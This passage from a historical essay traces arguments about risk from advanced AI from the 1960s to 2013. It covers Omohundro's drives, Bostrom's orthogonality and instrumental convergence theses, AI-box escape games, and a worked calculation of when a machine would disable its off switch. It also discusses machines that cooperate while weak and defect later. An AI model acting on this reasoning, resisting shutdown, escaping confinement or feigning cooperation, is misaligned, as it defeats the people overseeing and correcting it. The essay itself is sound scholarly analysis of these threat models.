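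Good's forecasts did not help his case. Muehlhauser (2016) collected them in a study of past AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project. In 1959 Good guessed 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century, and in 1970 he said 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates passed without such a machine. His argument is conditional and does not depend on any of them, but a researcher in 1980 had good reason to doubt him.

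Good's optimism also faded. He opened his 1965 paper by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In an autobiographical note of 1998, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

### Two surveys published in 1973

Computer scientists answered questions about the future of AI in two surveys published in 1973. The first, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), appeared at IJCAI, the field's main international conference. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The researchers divided AI into areas and listed hypothetical products that might come out of them. They then asked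 AI experts when a prototype and a commercial version of each product would appear, and whether its applications were possible and desirable. In their preface to the survey, they judged that machines were still far from the complexity of human thought. Because the questions were organised by product, they could show which uses of AI experts would welcome but revealed little about what experts thought of a machine escaping its makers' control.

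The other survey, the poll of 67 computer scientists mentioned earlier, did include a question about control. Michie reported the poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, a 1973 article in *Nature*. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the article gives few details of the method, and it is not clear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Respondents estimated when computing systems would have intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent chose 20 years or less, 32 percent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent chose more than 50 (the total is 101 because of rounding). Most respondents also expected success in machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

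Nearly three quarters of the sample therefore thought human-level machines were more than 20 years away, but about half of those who answered the question about an eventual machine takeover rated the risk "substantial" or worse. Long forecasts may have been compatible with concern because the question was about what would ultimately happen. "Substantial" is not a probability, and a respondent could imagine a takeover that left everyone alive. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that computer scientists of the time found the prospect absurd.

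### Minsky, Solomonoff and Moravec

Muehlhauser quotes Minsky as saying in 1961, at the age of 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." In 1967, Minsky expected that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

A 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach attributes more dramatic statements to Minsky, but its quotations are poor evidence. The article quotes Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would have average human intelligence. It would then educate itself to genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. The article also quotes him as saying that people might survive only at the machines' sufferance, perhaps as pets. Minsky denied the prediction in writing at the time and later called it made up. Muehlhauser also found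 plain errors in the article, including "Ronald Turing" for Alan Turing.

Minsky's 1984 afterword to *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's novella about a computer network, is a much better guide to his views. He warned that it is always dangerous to hand over responsibility for understanding how our wishes will be carried out. The more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more accidents we risk, and we may find out too late that it has misread our goals. Like Wiener, he illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw". He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to pursue goals and to make themselves steadily more powerful, because a small piece of careless design could be enough to make them put their own goals ahead of ours.

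Minsky's argument covers the premises about goals and correction and, more loosely, the one about speed. He was one of the most influential people in the field, and in 1984 he accepted much of what Samuel had denied in 1960. But he made the argument in an afterword to a work of fiction, drew his examples from other fiction, and proposed no experiment or line of research based on it.

Ray Solomonoff came closest to giving Good's explosion a mathematical form. He had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and founded the theory of machine learning based on algorithmic probability, which favours short programs as explanations of data. His 1985 paper "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" set out six future milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to machines with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. He modelled what would happen once a machine matched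 that community, assuming that computers get cheaper faster when more people and machines work on them. Cheaper computers let the same money buy more machine researchers, which make computers cheaper still. Relative growth speeds up as ability rises, which corresponds to *p* greater than 1 in the model above, and the equations reach an "infinity point" in a finite time.

Where Good wrote "unquestionably", Solomonoff's model states assumptions that a reader can dispute. The most important is that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. If the remaining problems get harder, or if each extra researcher adds less than the one before, the infinity point can move further into the future or disappear. Solomonoff asked his readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in one year, and he expected a social shock on that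 scale. Most of his suggestions were about how to use the rapid growth well.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, stated the danger most bluntly but still wanted to build intelligent machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote that such machines "threaten our existence" and that even those only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. He thought people had little choice, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would arrive sooner or later, and a bigger and more competent culture would be better at detecting and surviving it. A culture that grew fast enough would have "a finite chance of surviving forever".

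That phrase has a precise meaning. If the chance of destruction is 10 percent in every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and it falls toward zero over time. If growth instead halves the risk each century, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 percent. The calculation is sound, but it applies only if machines lower the total risk, and Moravec had just described them as a threat themselves.

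Moravec answered the argument by counting intelligent machines as humanity's survivors. He regarded them as our descendants, children of our minds rather than our bodies, and was content for them to inherit the future. A reader who shares this view can accept all four premises of the argument and not regard the result as a catastrophe. For a reader who cares about the people who would be replaced, Moravec's book describes the problem without solving it.

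### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

The ethical argument that did provoke AI researchers came from Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning a patient's statements into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated treatment.

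He described two kinds of project. He thought people should reject the first kind because the idea ought to disgust them. This included any plan to have a computer take over a human function that involves respect, understanding and love between people, such as psychotherapy. The second kind has irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, and is not the only way to meet a pressing need. His main example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared governments would use to listen in on telephone calls.

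Weizenbaum recalled that John McCarthy, who had named the field and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum considered it the wrong question, because a judge's authority comes partly from being a human who shares the life of the people in court. On this view, a program that always reached the same verdicts as a good judge would still be unfit for the job.

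McCarthy's review, "An Unreasonable Book", appeared the same year. He called the book moralistic and incoherent. He was mainly worried that Weizenbaum wanted certain research stopped on unclear moral grounds. McCarthy argued that vehement but vague moralising would invite abuse by whoever had the authority to enforce it.

McCarthy was right about the first category, because people differ in what disgusts them and Weizenbaum gave no way to settle a disagreement. A therapy program that helped patients who could not get a human therapist would be a hard case for Weizenbaum. The second category is much less vague, because people can use evidence to argue about whether a technology's effects are irreversible or unforeseeable and whether it meets a pressing need. Weizenbaum's fear of mass surveillance was also plausible.

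The book also dealt with the control of machines. In a chapter on incomprehensible programs, Weizenbaum took up Wiener's point that a machine can act faster than people can criticise it. He added that many large systems were already beyond anyone's understanding, because teams had patched them over years and the original programmers had left. An institution that relied on such a system could no longer say who was responsible for its decisions. This danger could arise without superhuman ability or an intelligence explosion. McCarthy did not deny that machines might surpass people. In 1977 he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take five to 500 years. The two men's quarrel probably drew in other researchers, as Good's proposal had not, because it concerned projects that already had staff and funding.

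### Vinge's essay

Vinge gathered many of these ideas under a new name at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. So that the deadline could not keep moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement in computer hardware, though he admitted that the software would be tricky and take many false starts.

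Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI programs, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He thought linking people and computers was probably easier than pure AI because it builds on minds that already work. So he urged researchers to take it as seriously as AI, and suggested, for example, letting teams of people and computers play in chess tournaments.

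Vinge quoted Good's 1965 argument and complained that Good had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". The complaint is fair to Good's 1965 paper but not to his 1970 paper. Vinge's own contribution was to explain why two safeguards proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler would fail: physically confining superhuman machines and building rules into them. On confinement, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of planning for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters, and sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The trick is the same as in Good's power-switch example, except that it relies on speed instead of charm.

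Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. He applied the same reasoning to countries, arguing that governments that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. He supported this strong political claim with little beyond the size of the economic and military advantage. He also treated safety purely as a disadvantage, though a buyer might well prefer a machine that does what he asks to a cleverer one that does not.

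Vinge accepted that the singularity might never come. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of ever more complex chips. He also reported on a 1992 workshop about building a thinking machine, held at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel computers. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority thought single neurons might be far more powerful than generally believed, which could leave machines short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the singularity did come, Vinge considered human extinction possible and suggested that other outcomes might be scarier.

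### Ignored, or discussed and left alone?

Prominent people in AI had discussed the risk a fair amount by 1993, and some of them thought the danger was real. The poll and Minsky's afterword are two examples. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes another. In June 1972, ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to address threats to humanity that might arise from intelligent machines. Michie was one of them. McCarthy had told him beforehand that programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that nobody knew how long they would take because they depended on fundamental discoveries.

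The founders of AI did not turn Good's intelligence explosion into a research subject, with problems that one person could state and another could solve or show to be misconceived. Work on the social effects of AI became more organised in the 1980s, but it focused on other questions. In *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Trappl (1985) brought together researchers including Nilsson to write about effects ranging from economic to military. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988), a technical report from the University of British Columbia, included work, privacy and decision-making among its main concerns. These priorities were sensible for people whose best commercial products were expert systems.

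By then, few researchers were forecasting human-level AI. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's. The field had learned to be careful after its early promises failed. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Vinge observed in 1993 that most of the controversy about AI was still over whether machines could equal people at all.

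Published rebuttals of Good were also scarce. When a reader of *AI Risk & Opportunity* complained that it left out the sceptics, its compiler asked for any criticism of the intelligence explosion from before 1993, and nobody in the discussion produced one. A comment thread is no substitute for a literature search, and the editor's note under Good's 1962 essay would have at least partly answered the request. But that note was a single paragraph about how hard some problems are in general, and nobody had gone on to ask whether machine design was one of them.

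## The case for risk is rebuilt outside mainstream AI, 2000–2013

By 1993, Good, Minsky, Moravec and Vinge had each described part of the danger, but nobody had assembled the parts into an argument with defined terms and stated premises. A few writers did this over the next twenty years, most of them from outside AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist, was the first to reach a large audience. He was a computer scientist who worked on operating systems and networking. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to autumn 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a conference.

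Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a machine or organism that copies itself can spread. He expected that by 2030 people would build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He took from Moravec the idea that a species rarely survives a contest with a superior competitor. His remedy was "relinquishment", or giving up some lines of research altogether.

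Joy's standing made the essay hard to ignore. Karin (2000), who directed a partnership of American supercomputing centres, replied that July and noted that Joy had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee and had repeated his worries on CNN. John Seely Brown, of the Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto, and the historian Paul Duguid objected that Joy had predicted where the technologies would lead without considering the governments, companies and citizens who would shape them. The criticism is fair, though it assumes that these people would notice the danger in time. Joy also said little about what an intelligent machine would try to do, which became the central question of the work that followed.

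### The Singularity Institute and where the papers appeared

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, in 2000. A Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, introduces him as a "stubbornly original theorist" who never attended college. The Institute originally aimed to build a superintelligence. As Burden et al. recount, Yudkowsky's default scenario was that the first AI able to rewrite itself would quickly gain the potential for almost absolute physical power. He thought people could still make such a machine "Friendly", meaning benevolent and on the whole beneficial to humanity. The Institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and concentrated on making it safe. Yudkowsky came to regard most of what he had written before 2002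 as obsolete.

The Institute published his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) itself, without sending them to a journal. His 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", appeared in an Oxford University Press collection co-edited by Nick Bostrom, another leading advocate of the case for risk.

Bostrom's papers moved gradually towards the academic mainstream. He was in Yale's philosophy department when his 2002 paper on existential risks came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The journal was peer-reviewed, but it had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and its readers already took such questions seriously. The paperclip example appeared in a 2003 conference volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics. *When machines outsmart humans* (Bostrom, 2003) took the subject to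 *Futures*, a journal of forecasting and policy. The clearest case of outside review is his 2012 paper in *Minds and Machines*, a journal of philosophy and AI, in which he thanked three anonymous referees. The referees could check whether his claims were clear and consistent, but nobody could yet test those claims against a superintelligent machine.

None of these papers appeared at the main AI conferences. The closest venue for any of the technical arguments was the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), held in Memphis in 2008 for researchers trying to build human-level AI directly.

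### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro presented his argument at a workshop after that conference. He had published on learning algorithms since the 1980s, which makes him an AI researcher, unlike Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine with a harmless goal may still do harm. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. In the talk, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined an intelligent system as one that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it was a neural network or a theorem prover.

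Omohundro's argument starts with self-improvement. Finding a better algorithm takes the robot some effort once and helps it in every later game, so it has a reason to look for one. But a careless change could alter its goal, and then it would work against its present aims for the rest of its existence. So it also has a reason to study its own design and make its goal explicit before changing anything. Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid self-improvement, because a machine that could not edit its own code might build another machine to do the improved calculations.

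The second drive is towards rationality in the economist's sense. Omohundro's example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100, this person can make three trips, each to a city they prefer, and end up back where they started with $300 less. The expected utility theorem, which dates from the 1940s, generalises the example. In Omohundro's version, an agent avoids all such losses only if it behaves as though it gave every outcome a number, or utility, and maximised the probability-weighted average. People and animals lose only the irrational habits that their rivals exploit, but a machine that can inspect itself could remove the others before any rival exploited them.

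This step is weaker than it looks because, as Bostrom pointed out in his 2012 paper, an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if somebody offers it the right bets. If nobody does, or if the agent refuses to bet, the drawbacks of perfect consistency may outweigh its benefits.

The third drive is to keep the same goal. If someone tried to make the robot value checkers as well, it would play less chess, so the change would be bad by its present standard. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A machine might have a strange goal about its own goal, such as wanting its stored utility function to read zero. It might delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. Or it might adopt a goal of revenge and show this to its rivals to deter attacks.

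The fourth is to protect the robot's measure of success. Suppose the robot counts the games it has won, and its goal is to make that count as large as possible. It can stop playing and just increase the number, much like laboratory rats that ignored food and pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. That is harder than he made it sound, because a machine learns about the world only through its sensors and records, and it can tamper with those too.

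The last two drives are self-protection and acquiring resources. A chess-playing robot can't play if it is switched off, and it can play better with more computers and money. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued that such a robot might therefore break into computers and rob banks. It might also kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

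### The switch, with numbers

The argument about the off switch does not require the machine to fear death. Suppose that achieving its goal is worth 100, that there is a 20 percent chance of someone switching it off first, and that disabling the switch would use up effort worth 5. If it is off, it achieves nothing. Its two options are then worth

- leaving the switch alone: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80
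- disabling the switch: 100 − 5 = 95

It disables the switch. More generally, disabling is better whenever *pG* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *G* is the value of the goal and *c* is the value lost by disabling the switch. In this example, disabling is better if the chance of a shutdown is above 5 percent.

The result depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the attempt always works. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time and failure leads to certain shutdown, then by the same arithmetic it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75, and the machine does better to leave the switch alone. Resisting is worthwhile only if the success rate is above 85 percent. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued more generally that an AI unsure of winning has less reason to fight people and more reason to cooperate with them. This is reassuring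 about weak machines, but stops being so as they become more capable.

Another assumption is that being switched off is worth nothing to the machine. If the operators only want to repair it, and it expects to achieve 90 after they restart it with the same goal, then leaving the switch alone is worth 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 98, and it has no reason to resist. The argument also assumes that the machine cares about nothing except its goal. If disobeying the operators lowered its score by another 20, disabling the switch would be worth only 75. Choosing the right penalty is not straightforward, and this problem later became part of the research on corrigibility. Some goals do not produce the drives at all. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of using as few resources as possible.

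The machine must also know that the switch exists and be able to do something about it. An ordinary chess program does not meet these conditions, because it searches through board positions and no move affects its power supply. Omohundro's paper was about sufficiently advanced systems that plan in the physical world, which researchers had not built in 2008. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, read him as writing about "AIs of the kind we already have", and his argument would be wrong about those.

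Audiences were often hostile. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled people standing up red in the face and shouting that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others told him that he was treating machines as human, or that his argument applied only to systems that had evolved. Those two complaints are mistaken, since the argument doesn't rely on human instinct or evolutionary history. The complaint about economics is stronger, because Omohundro assumed that capable machines would come to resemble ideal economic agents, and his evidence was a theorem about ideal agents rather than observations of machines.

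### Orthogonality and convergence

Omohundro's argument left open where a bad goal would come from. One answer was that a machine could have almost any goal, however intelligent it was. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. In this example, the goal results from a mistake by well-meaning programmers.

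Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that even a machine confined to a text screen might talk its way out. For the second claim he cited "preliminary experimental evidence", a game in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade another person over a text link to release him. Yudkowsky won the first two games, in 2002, and later reported winning one of three more. These results suggest that a person's promise to keep an AI confined is unreliable, but the players were volunteers, no real AI was involved, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody could examine what had persuaded the players who released him.

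Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general claim as the orthogonality thesis. He defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. By this definition, a system that plans brilliantly to count the grains of sand on a beach is intelligent, whatever anyone thinks of its goal. He acknowledged some limits to the thesis, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

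Bostrom answered the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. He argued that the thesis holds even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, because a machine could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them, or could grasp them but have stronger desires. His argument is convincing as long as intelligence means skill at planning. A critic who counts wisdom as part of intelligence is using a different definition, and would still need to explain why a machine without wisdom could not be dangerous.

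Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible, and in a footnote he denied that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The thesis therefore does not show that bad goals are likely. To argue that, he relied on a brief further claim that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This is plausible if a programmer writes out the goal by hand, because "count the digits" is a shorter instruction than "do what is good for people", but it is less clear if the machine learns its goals from human examples.

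In the second half of the paper, Bostrom reworked Omohundro's list under the name of instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He noted that most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. He described five things that would help with a wide range of goals and was more careful than Omohundro about the exceptions.

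| What the agent has reason to seek | Why it helps with most goals | When the reason fails |
|---|---|---|
| Its own survival | It can keep working towards the goal | Copies or successors with the same goal will do the work |
| An unchanged final goal | Its future self will still pursue that goal | Partners deal only with agents that visibly change their goals |
| Better thinking | It makes better decisions | Reliable advice is available, or the extra thinking costs too much |
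| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Development costs more than it will ever repay |
| More resources | Matter and energy serve nearly any purpose | Gathering them is expensive, or rivals already hold them |

Bostrom thought that keeping its goal was more fundamental to a machine than surviving, because software can copy itself. A machine might accept being shut down if its replacement had the same goal, as in the repair example above. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) later used the second exception in the table to challenge a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. It argued that if agents gain by adopting goals that others will trust or fear, their intelligence will influence which goals they end up with.

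Modest goals do not remove the problem. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. If there is no penalty for checking, it will always do slightly better by checking again, and more resources allow more checks. The example depends heavily on that assumption, because even a tiny penalty for each check would make the machine stop.

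Bostrom still disagreed with Joy. In 2003 he argued that if superintelligence was possible, somebody would probably build it eventually. People could face the dangers of nanotechnology before those of superintelligence, or they could build superintelligence first and have its help with nanotechnology. He concluded that they should build it "with great care, as soon as possible". Building it first is better only if careful work does not take much longer than careless work, and he gave no evidence about that.

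### What goal to give it

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter distinguished two ways of getting the goal wrong: technical failure, in which the machine does not do what its designers intended, and philosophical failure, in which it does but they intended the wrong thing. He illustrated technical failure with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks and found that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story is probably a legend, but the fault does occur in systems that learn from examples.

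Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, addressed the philosophical kind. The machine's goal would be to work out what people would want, as Burden et al. quote it, "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He illustrated the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You want the diamond and ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who understood what you wanted would hand you box B. The machine would do the same for humanity, but only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Bostrom had made a similar suggestion in 2003, that people could ask a superintelligence how they would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time.

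The example is easy because you want one thing and are mistaken about one fact. Extrapolation is much harder when people's values conflict, or when thinking longer would make someone a different person. The goal is sensible, but Yudkowsky did not settle how much agreement the machine would need before acting, and he offered the idea as a guide to design rather than something a programmer could implement.

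### Chalmers's argument and two replies

The philosopher David Chalmers, well known for his work on consciousness, gave the speed premise its most explicit form. His article "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

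1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" and "before too long" to mean within centuries, and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his prediction was much less bold than Vinge's. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using abilities they have, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

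Chalmers gave several arguments for the first premise, including that the brain is a machine whose workings people will eventually be able to copy in a computer. The second premise assumes that people will build AI by a method they can extend, for instance by running the same program on better hardware. Having children produces human intelligence, but parents cannot extend that method to produce children far more intelligent than any human. The third premise assumes that a more intelligent designer can produce a proportionately more intelligent machine. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, the 25th successor is about 10.8 times as capable as the first machine. Good had left open whether gains would continue at a steady rate or shrink, as in Walsh's example. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as one of the main ways his argument could fail.

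This form makes it easier to see where people disagree. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen assigned probabilities to a similar chain, in which people build human-level machines, the machines rapidly improve themselves, and this transforms society beyond recognition. He thought a reasonable person could choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two steps and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.002, and multiplying the highest gives about 0.73. This range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but it implies that anyone who is confident in either direction needs to justify that confidence.

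The journal printed more than twenty commentaries on Chalmers in 2012, some of them by AI researchers. Drew McDermott of Yale, who had written in 1976 about how close the field was to crackpottery, believed that minds are a kind of computation and had no objection to AI in principle. But he did not think Chalmers had shown that machines would go on improving far beyond human level. His doubt is reasonable, because a team could reach human-level AI through a long series of tricks without learning how to go further. Chalmers answered, as he largely had in the original article, that intelligence may well have an upper limit, but that there is no particular reason to expect it just above the human level. This weakens the case for a limit near human level, but it does not show that machines would get far beyond that level within decades.

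In "Can Intelligence Explode?", Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University asked what an intelligence explosion would mean and distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. If a computer running a society of minds sped up both the minds and their surroundings a thousandfold, the inhabitants would notice no change. People outside would see events go by too quickly to follow, but the minds inside would be no cleverer.

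Hutter also had a mathematical reason to doubt that intelligence could grow without limit. He and his student Shane Legg had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measured it by averaging the agent's expected success over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described, achieves the highest possible score, but nobody can build it because it needs infinite computing power. The existence of a maximum score rules out infinite intelligence on this measure, but it doesn't rule out the kind of machine Bostrom described, which only has to be much better than people.

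### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Ben Goertzel had co-edited the proceedings in which Omohundro's paper appeared, and he was trying to build human-level AI himself. The Singularity Institute had helped pay for his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he had held the title of Director of Research at the institute. In October 2010, after some readers had told him that continuing the project was practically equivalent to killing everybody, he wrote a long reply, which appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

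Goertzel accepted that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, but he objected to what he called the "Scary Idea", that it was highly likely to do so if built without a proof of its safety. He could not find a clear argument for this idea, so he assembled one from the beliefs of the Institute's supporters. They held that a mind picked at random would probably not care about people, and that human values are so fragile that a machine which nearly shared them might still ruin everything. They also thought that a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in a machine's intelligence through self-improvement, was fairly likely, and that it would probably end badly unless it started from a provably friendly design.

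Goertzel found the first claim plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were robust, since they had already taken many forms and survived. He expected slow progress up to about human level, and a hard takeoff only after that, if at all. He also criticized the Institute's remedy, arguing that nobody could define friendliness precisely enough to prove anything about it, and that a proof about a physical machine would rest on current physics, which might turn out to be wrong. He proposed building simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics by experiment before deciding whether to go further. He thought stopping would also do harm, because advanced AI could cure diseases that were killing people every day.

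Yudkowsky had made the claim about fragile values in a 2009 essay. He gave the example of a machine that has every human value except a dislike of boredom. It might work out the single best experience and repeat it forever, a future most people would consider nearly worthless. Goertzel's point about history does not answer this example, because the societies he had in mind were all made up of humans, who shared a dislike of boredom and much else. But the example assumes that a machine will get one value completely wrong and then pursue the others to the limit, and Yudkowsky did not show that this was likely.

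Supporters of the Institute thought Goertzel had conceded the main point. If human extinction was possible and he could not estimate the odds, they did not see why he should go ahead. He had anticipated this objection, and answered that showing that something terrible is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He was right about that, and the same gap exists between Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and a forecast of disaster. But even a small chance of extinction can justify a great deal of caution, so this point alone could not settle whether he should go ahead.

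Bostrom's 2012 paper, which did not mention Goertzel, contains a better reply to the plan for artificial toddlers. A machine with a bad goal may cooperate while that serves the goal, then stop once it can achieve more by other means. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. This argument weakens the case for relying on experiments to guarantee safety, though early systems could still reveal other faults. Goertzel's criticism of the alternative also still stood, because nobody had a proof to offer instead.

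The disagreement remained friendly. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, opened a public exchange by listing what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general.

### Hanson's objection to a local takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before turning to economics. He expected machines to transform the world, but he doubted that a single machine in one laboratory could improve quickly enough to overtake everyone else combined.

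His main evidence was economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial age. The shifts to farming and industry sped up growth roughly 280-fold and 60-fold. A third shift of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But neither earlier shift had given a single village or factory control of the world, because innovations spread and even the leaders depended on trade.

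Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern because he thought intelligence was mostly a large collection of useful parts and accumulated knowledge. On this view, no single insight makes a machine dramatically better, and a company that improves one part gains more by selling it and buying the rest than by inventing everything itself. Yudkowsky replied that firms and farmers had never been able to redesign the brains doing the work, whereas a machine that improved its own thinking would also get better at making the next improvement. He argued that a modest change in design can matter a great deal, since human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees but have had a far greater effect on the world.

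Hanson and Yudkowsky each relied on evidence that had a weakness. Hanson's pattern includes only two earlier transitions, and neither involved a new kind of mind. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees leaves out how long it took humans to get ahead. People with modern brains lived as foragers for most of their history, and their later power came from knowledge that many groups built up and shared, which fits Hanson's account fairly well. Hanson's position also offered only limited comfort, because the goals premise still applies if many machines with the wrong goals, rather than a single one, come to dominate the economy.

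### Dismissal and concern among practitioners

Researchers who noticed the argument often answered it very briefly. In January 2013, the philosopher Huw Price wrote in the *New York Times* that the risk deserved study. Dechter (2013) responded in *Is AI scary?*, a post on a machine learning group's blog, that as someone who had been toiling for many months on an AI algorithm, he was "not remotely worried". That kind of experience is good evidence that progress is difficult and may take a long time, but not evidence about what a capable machine would do once it existed.

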